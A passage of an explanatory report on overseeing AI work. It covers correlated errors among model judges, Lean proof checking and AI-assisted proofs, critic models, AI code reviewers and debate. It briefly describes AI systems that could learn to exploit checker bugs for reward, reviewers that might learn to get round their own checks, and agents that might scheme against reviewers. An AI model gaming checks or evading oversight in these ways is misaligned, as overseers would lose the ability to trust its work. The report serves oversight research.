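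Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. The measure therefore compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

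For example, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent and score 0. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Goel and colleagues refine this by using the probability each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

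Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher similarity scores, and the questions' difficulty did not seem to explain much of this. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

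Two models can let fewer errors through even as their errors become more similar. Suppose two weak models each get 40 questions in 100 wrong and share 20 of those errors, while two strong models each get 10 wrong and share 8. The strong pair shares fewer errors, but the second strong model would expose only a fifth of the first one's errors, while the second weak model would expose half. Adding a second model therefore helps less as people come to depend on it more. Both trends come from multiple-choice tests of models released before mid-2025, so they may not hold for newer systems or for long pieces of research.

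### Does it help to mix models from different companies?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven companies and asked them whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel, using a formula from survey statistics. If *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

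k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the panel was wrong on 37 per cent of the items where the models disagreed. Across all items, the majority was right only slightly more often than the best single model, at 72.0 per cent compared with 71.8 per cent. On two further sets of questions, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

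Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The paper predicted that models from the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors, but neither factor explained the overlap.

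Some of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and a model whose answer differed from the human majority's on those wasn't clearly wrong. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favours people, because their majority defined the right answers. It also treats all the annotators as interchangeable.

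### Ten papers that share an assumption

The same problem can occur when every checker does its job properly. Bowkis and colleagues give shared mistakes among agents as one reason to expect undetected errors, and they also describe how sound studies can add up to a false conclusion. They imagine an AI agent writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The papers look like ten separate reasons for confidence, but all of them depend on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, so if that theory is wrong, none of them is good evidence.

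An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Reviewers start by giving the new agent a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, ten such results give odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, against scheming, so the chance that the agent is scheming appears to be about 0.1 per cent.

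Now suppose that, even after the ten papers, there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and that the results have no bearing on scheming if it is. The chance of scheming is then

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent, a hundred times higher. Further papers that rely on the theory can't reduce it below 10 per cent unless they also make the theory more credible. A reviewer could read all ten papers, confirm every experiment and still approve the new agent on a badly mistaken estimate.

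Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to three sources: the agents share training, the human reviewers share biases, and the field shares methods and concepts. Some of it is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but anyone who compared the papers only two at a time would miss some of it. Suppose a person tosses two coins and records how each one lands and whether they match. Any one of these three facts gives no clue to either of the others, but any two determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly, because if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would lose its value.

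Human research has these problems too. The ten papers are a hypothetical example from Bowkis and colleagues, but the measurements of shared errors among models indirectly support their claim that AI will make the problem worse.

### Checkers that fail for different reasons

Since adding similar checkers gives little extra protection, most proposed remedies try to make the checkers different. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers deliberately look for ways in which all the parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. For AI research, this might mean testing a conclusion with an experiment that doesn't use the theory behind the earlier papers. A randomized mathematical test, such as Freivalds' test for matrix products, goes further, because the errors it misses depend on the random numbers and not on how anyone thinks.

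A different method of checking can still miss the same errors. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several of them fail together. They suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Even two programs that check mathematical proofs can fail together if they share a faulty component.

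People may also make different errors from AI checkers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the items, the groups were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 per cent of the items.

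People's errors correlated with the models' errors at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated with each other at 0.60. Either model was therefore better paired with a person than with the other model. However, Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models often failed. If a system were far better than people at a task, it would make fewer errors that people could correct.

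The difference was also hard to use to improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of deciding whether to follow the people or the model on each item, mostly based on how confident each was. Even with the best-performing rule in each case, the combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

Showing people the model's suggestions made their errors more like the model's. Groups working unaided were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but on only 20.6 per cent when they first saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. When Gemini instead divided the task into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. This second kind of help raised people's overall accuracy slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have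 thought it a success. The groups' miss rate on unsafe plans rose from 10.3 per cent to 18.8 per cent with the first kind of help and 15.1 per cent with the second.

Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove that the assistance caused these changes. Still, the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and it resembles the deference that Recchia and colleagues found in people who researched GPT-4's answers. Shi and colleagues suggest recording a reviewer's own judgement before showing the model's, which would be an easy precaution, but they did not test it. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

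Where one wrong acceptance would do great harm, a disagreement between checkers can trigger a safe response instead of a vote. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results, so nobody had to work out which program was right. This method sometimes stops trains unnecessarily, and it offers no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

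For large bodies of research, Bowkis and colleagues point to the Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety engineering that links each conclusion to the evidence and assumptions behind it, with a probability for each link. If ten papers rely on one theory, the diagram shows the theory once and links it to all ten, so doubt about the theory lowers confidence in each paper. The diagram can include only assumptions somebody has noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues give no evidence on how well it would work for AI-written research.

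They also propose that an agent condense a large collection of papers into a few new studies, which people could check more carefully. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would score well if its predictions were right. People would have less to read and fewer connections to track. But if the original papers all rest on a false assumption, new studies that score well will probably rest on it too.

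## What happened when machines checked proofs that no one could read?

During 2026, AI systems produced proofs that were too long for people to check in the usual way, so mathematicians relied on a proof assistant called Lean instead. A proof assistant is a program that takes a proof written in an exact language and, unlike a human reader or a language model, accepts it only if every step follows logically.

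### How Lean checks a proof

Someone who wants to prove a result in Lean writes a statement of the theorem, followed by a formal proof. This is a complete example:

`theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is 2 + 2 = 4. The proof is the single word `rfl`, an instruction to compute both sides and check that they are equal. If the author changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the proof.

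Longer proofs combine earlier results. Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a procedure that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose its library contains a proof that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3. If an author supplies a proof that 18 is a multiple of 6, the procedure returns a proof that 18 is a multiple of 3. If the author instead supplies a proof that 18 is a multiple of 2, Lean rejects it because it doesn't prove that 18 is a multiple of 6. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each supplied proof matches what the procedure requires, and it repeats this check a great many times for a proof with millions of lines.

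The rest of Lean helps authors find proofs, and mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel checks the result. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs, and think it suits AI-assisted mathematics. A formal proof, like the factors of a large number, is a certificate that people can check without trusting the AI system that found it.

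An unfinished proof in Lean can look finished. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will process the file with only a warning. An author can also add the desired result as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, which reveals both tricks. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for judging claimed proofs, also covers whether the code compiles and whether Lean is really checking the proof.

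The kernel is itself a program, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The project's website, Lean (2026), lists several and invites anyone to submit more. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

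### A false result that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker because each had a bug.

On 28 July, Lean (2026) released a repair for the kernel bug, crediting Ramana Kumar with discovering it and Kiran Gopinathan with reporting it. The kernel did not fully check one kind of definition, so a maliciously written file could make it accept any theorem, including a contradiction. An external checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

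Lean's developers fixed the kernel. The nanoda bug had already been found separately, and a fix was available, so they urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. They also promised more testing and more independent checkers.

The two bugs were unrelated, so the failure did not have a common cause. Independent checkers protect well against accidental mistakes, but someone who knows of a bug in each can write an invalid proof that passes both every time.

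An AI system could learn to write proofs that exploit a bug in Lean without anyone intending it. If developers trained the system to produce whatever Lean accepts, such a proof would earn the same reward as a valid one. Adding checkers would still help, because a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every one of them.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of them since 2000.

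In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. According to 24tv.ua's *Неизвестная модель OpenAI решила математическую задачу, над которой работали почти 100 лет* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents produced a 165-page proof in 88 hours. The company's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. OpenAI published both the paper and the Lean code, and a reader could easily assume that the code confirmed the paper.

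In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that it did not. They begin with a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, but they wrote a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this argument into a Lean proof. The model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

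The same thing can happen whenever an AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, an intermediate result about an equation that determines an unknown function φ from a given function F. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives (its rates of change) by the size of F and its derivatives. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest result in the Lean code uses the first m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it requires more information about F.

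The extra derivative comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies. In the paper, the contribution of a wave of frequency k shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean code uses a fourth power. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so the number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r. Their combined contribution in the paper therefore shrinks roughly as r × 1/r³, or 1/r², fast enough for the total to be finite. Four derivatives may well be enough, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, but Lean has checked only the version with five.

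The other difference is larger. The paper uses a published theorem to bound the effect of pressure in a large region, while the Lean code proves a different bound without that theorem. The code's bound contains an additional quantity, which measures how sharply the velocity varies from place to place, and it does not imply the paper's bound.

These differences don't undermine the main theorem, because the Lean proof reaches it with five derivatives, without the paper's stronger bound. A mathematician who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen can rely on the Lean code, provided that it states the theorem correctly. But anyone who uses the paper's Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, with four derivatives, is relying on an argument that still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI described its code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean either the main theorems or every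 lemma.

People had not finished that review by the end of the year. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported on 20 November that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had not yet fully checked it.

### When the statement itself is mistranslated

A mistranslated theorem is worse than a mistranslated proof, because the kernel then certifies the wrong result. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which an author defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, where *x*, *y* and *n* are non-negative whole numbers, no such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets *n* to 0 without warning, and Lean accepts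 theorems about a number that does not meet the author's definition.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. As with the halting problem, a translator could avoid the difficulty in practice by rejecting any text without a proof that the number exists.

Meta's experience in the spring of 2026 is more worrying evidence. The company claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations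 were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, warns that automated techniques can produce plausible arguments that are unreliable or even incorrect, and that people struggle to distinguish from correct proofs (quoted in Bastounis and colleagues). The warning covers formal proofs too, because someone has to translate between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. At Meta, experts noticed the errors quickly, partly because they already knew the textbook results. They would have had less to compare against if an AI system had stated and proved something new.

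### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, some without formal proofs. People must check the reasoning in those themselves. At the rate of First Proof's June round, producing two reports on every manuscript would take about 555 specialists. A formal proof reduces that work considerably, but someone must still confirm that each Lean statement matches the manuscript's theorem.

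OpenAI also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem, so outsiders can't check it, whatever checks the company has made. Formalising this problem would also be unusually delicate, because it requires mathematicians to construct a quantum theory that meets certain standards and show that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. A kernel could check such a proof only after somebody had written those standards in Lean, and it wouldn't check whether they had been written correctly.

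### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann Hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and returns another. A complex number has two parts, so it can be pictured as a point on a plane. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the inputs for which the function returns zero determine how much the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. Some of these inputs are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the first part is one half.

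On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to finish.

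The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement in full. In it, they judged that the proof met all four of their requirements: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

They could be confident about the formal statement because people had written it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have examined it carefully. The statement, only a few lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean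 assigns it one anyway. Excluding 1 avoids the kind of trap that Bastounis and colleagues describe.

To confirm that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not an easier one, the communities put Mathlib's version in a separate file that used none of his code. Two independent tools compared that version with his theorem and found an exact match.

They also took precautions against bugs and sabotage. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and a malicious one might interfere with the check. The communities therefore exported the proof as a plain record of its logical steps, with nothing for the computer to run. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted this record. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This guarantee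 addresses the worry that the exported proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's own logic, which every faithful copy of the kernel would share.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public record of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the record as it stood on 22 November.

| What could have gone wrong | What people did | Result by 22 November |
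|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann Hypothesis | Compared it with Mathlib's statement, using two tools | Exact match |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | Listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The published file differs from what the code produces | Rebuilt it on an isolated computer | All 61.5 billion bytes identical |
| One checker has a bug | Ran nanoda, con-leche and other checkers | All accepted the proof |
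| The source code tampers with the checker | Checked an inert export | Accepted |

HeadTopics reports that con-leche took about 3 minutes and nanoda about 28. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted five of the files only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps. Two further runs of Lean's official kernel had not finished by 22 November, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check the definitions, because a subtly wrong version of the zeta function would probably fail to produce those statements.

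These checks are far more thorough than human referees could have done in a day, or perhaps in a decade. An error would have to be in a short statement that experts had examined, or get past several separately written checkers, including two with proofs of their reliability. Such a proof doesn't cover every fault in the computer that runs the checker, but different computers are unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

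The two communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered a broader version, for a family of functions named after the mathematician Dirichlet. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that this version does not cover every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Alpöge admitted he was not an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought the formal proof was extremely likely to be correct but said that no human yet understood it. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University called the computer "way pickier than I am" but said he would still have to work to understand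 the proof himself.

Alpöge published no paper that the Lean code could mistranslate, so the fault that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's work could not arise. It may arise later as people write explanations of the code, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already posted a draft of one by 22 November. Bastounis and colleagues warn that translating a Lean proof back into ordinary language is as hard as translating a proof into Lean, so a mistaken explanation could gain credibility from a correct proof.

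Shortening the proof should help, because useless steps make the important ideas harder to find. They do not make the proof invalid, since the kernel checks them too. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* quotes Alpöge as saying that the Lean code contains a lot of garbage but still compiles. He also said that a widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the written argument was a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

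The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted the result for its prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported in early December that the institute was still discussing what to do.

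In a second paper from 20 November, a 79-page work on Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Other people can't complete the check without it, however good their software is.

### What people must still trust

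Formal checking reduces the number of things people have to trust. They no longer need to trust Claude or find a referee who can follow 17 million lines, but they do have to trust the kernel, which several teams can test and rewrite. If they also want to rely on a written explanation, they have to trust whoever translated between it and the code. Most importantly, they have to trust that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because a kernel can't check that.

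That last task was about as easy as it can be for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement was short and experts had agreed on it before anyone had a proof to defend. When an AI system writes a new theorem as well as its proof, somebody has to study every definition in the statement, and may have no established version of the statement to compare it with. An unfamiliar concept could take weeks to check even if the kernel checked the proof in minutes.

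Programmers can use the same method on software, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that use Lean. But it is harder to state exactly what a program should do. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program never changes the total amount of money in all accounts. A program that sent every payment to the wrong customer would meet that requirement. The bank could also require that the named recipient receives the money, but a program that published every customer's balance would still pass, because each requirement rules out only errors that somebody has thought of.

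Most other work has no such statement. No list of conditions captures what makes a diagnosis sensible, a contract fair, a history book accurate or a new AI system safe to release. A company could define "safe" precisely enough for Lean and describe the system and its surroundings in the same language. Even if the kernel checked every step of a proof that the system was safe, the company could still release a system that harms people in a way the definition left out.

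## Can AI help people judge work they cannot check themselves?

For most work, nobody can write the exact statement that a program like Lean needs, so a person still has to judge the result. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods use AI to leave the person less to judge. A critic model points out possible errors for a person to confirm. In a debate, two systems argue until their disagreement narrows to a point a person can settle. In prover–verifier training, a system learns to write answers that a weaker checker can follow.

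### Critic models

In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review computer code, and remarked that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler. CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the lines that look wrong and comments on each. In one example, a user wanted a function that would open files only in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code only checked that the file's location began with those characters, so it would also accept a file in /safedir_old. CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named folder would get past the check.

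*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. OpenAI paid programmers to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers could try a critic on the altered code, and OpenAI told them to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the same code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because people disagreed more about which critiques were good.

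For comparison, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

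A second test used bugs that ChatGPT had introduced without being asked to and that an earlier reviewer had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 63 per cent of the time, and preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60 per cent of the time. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone. People often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the team would probably also miss a bug that CriticGPT missed.

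The main benefit of including a person was fewer false alarms. CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, and the rate for teams of a person and CriticGPT was in between. Longer critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made rating mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

A person had already caught every natural bug in the test, so the results provide little evidence about errors that people miss. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring those errors by running CriticGPT on answers that a trainer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor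 rating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and persuasive but false critiques could have lowered some ratings.

In a more demanding experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed people pairs of solutions to hard problems from programming competitions. One solution in each pair passed the official tests and the other failed. People had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find the solutions, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw.

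### Reviewers that can run the code

CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI built into Codex, its programming system. This reviewer can read all the code in a project and run it, which helps it find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

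Programmers stop using a reviewer that interrupts them too often, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat higher miss rate in return for fewer false alarms. They wanted the reviewer to make only those comments for which the following sum is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, reading and checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 30 per cent chance of being correct is worth 18 − 10 − 14, or −6 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not make it. The break-even chance is 37.5 per cent. Leaving out comments below that threshold is sensible for ordinary bugs, but the programmer then never hears about many subtle ones. For a flaw that could expose customers' data, the possible saving is far larger, so even a doubtful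 warning is worth making.

Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46 per cent for code written entirely by Codex and 53 per cent for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. However, these figures leave out the bugs it missed.

To estimate how often the AI reviewer misses bugs, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a smaller share of these bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and as its computing power decreased, its performance fell faster on Codex's code. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may well share blind spots. The test can't reveal blind spots that the earlier reviewer also had. The team also watches for signs that the model is learning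 to get round its own checks, but has no clean way to measure this.

More recent experiments suggest that AI reviewers still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in code and analysis, and several models reviewed the work. An automated program matched their combined reviews to only 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, though it may have overlooked some correct reports. Asking models to reason more carefully can also make their reviews less accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that had to explain their verdicts and suggest corrections more often reported errors in correct code.

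### How a debate works

An AI critic lists possible faults in the work, and the person has to decide which are real. In a debate, another system defends the work against the critic. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate between AI systems with a large piece of software. One system writes the code, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by going through it step by step. The opponent then picks out a step that uses a shared library and claims the library doesn't behave as described. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number,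 without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate is appealing largely because it can narrow down a long argument quickly. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step left to check. An argument of a million steps would take about 20 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a mathematical version of this result, but assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

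### Do debates help people choose the right answer?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert or AI system argues for one answer. The experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human and model judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues also mention a 2024 result in which stronger consultants persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate.

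These early experiments mostly used questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The judges lacked information, but they could have understood the stories if they had read them. A person judging a superhuman system may lack the necessary understanding, which is harder for a debater to supply. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the judge hears only one side and that side is wrong half of the time.

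*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) controlled for the chance that judges already knew the answers. In both studies, debate made people more accurate and consultancy did not.

| Trial | Method | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
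| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| October 2026 trial | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| October 2026 trial | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, consultancy did the most harm to people who began with mainstream beliefs. When the consultant disagreed with them, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, so a single persuasive system could talk people out of correct beliefs. Debate instead raised this group's accuracy by about seven points.

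The debate group in the 2026 trial improved by 16 points, but it had started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead. People still gave the wrong answer 42 per cent of the time after a debate. A smaller improvement on related topics could easily have been due to chance.

People can't judge every debate during training, so developers would need models to judge many of them. The evidence on model judges is mixed. The 2026 trial found that, unlike people, weaker models did not correct their judgements through debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable, but it addresses a different question: whether debate helps a weaker judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward.

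That paper also summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate may therefore raise the limit on how strong a system people can supervise, but not remove it.

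### When neither side can find the flaw

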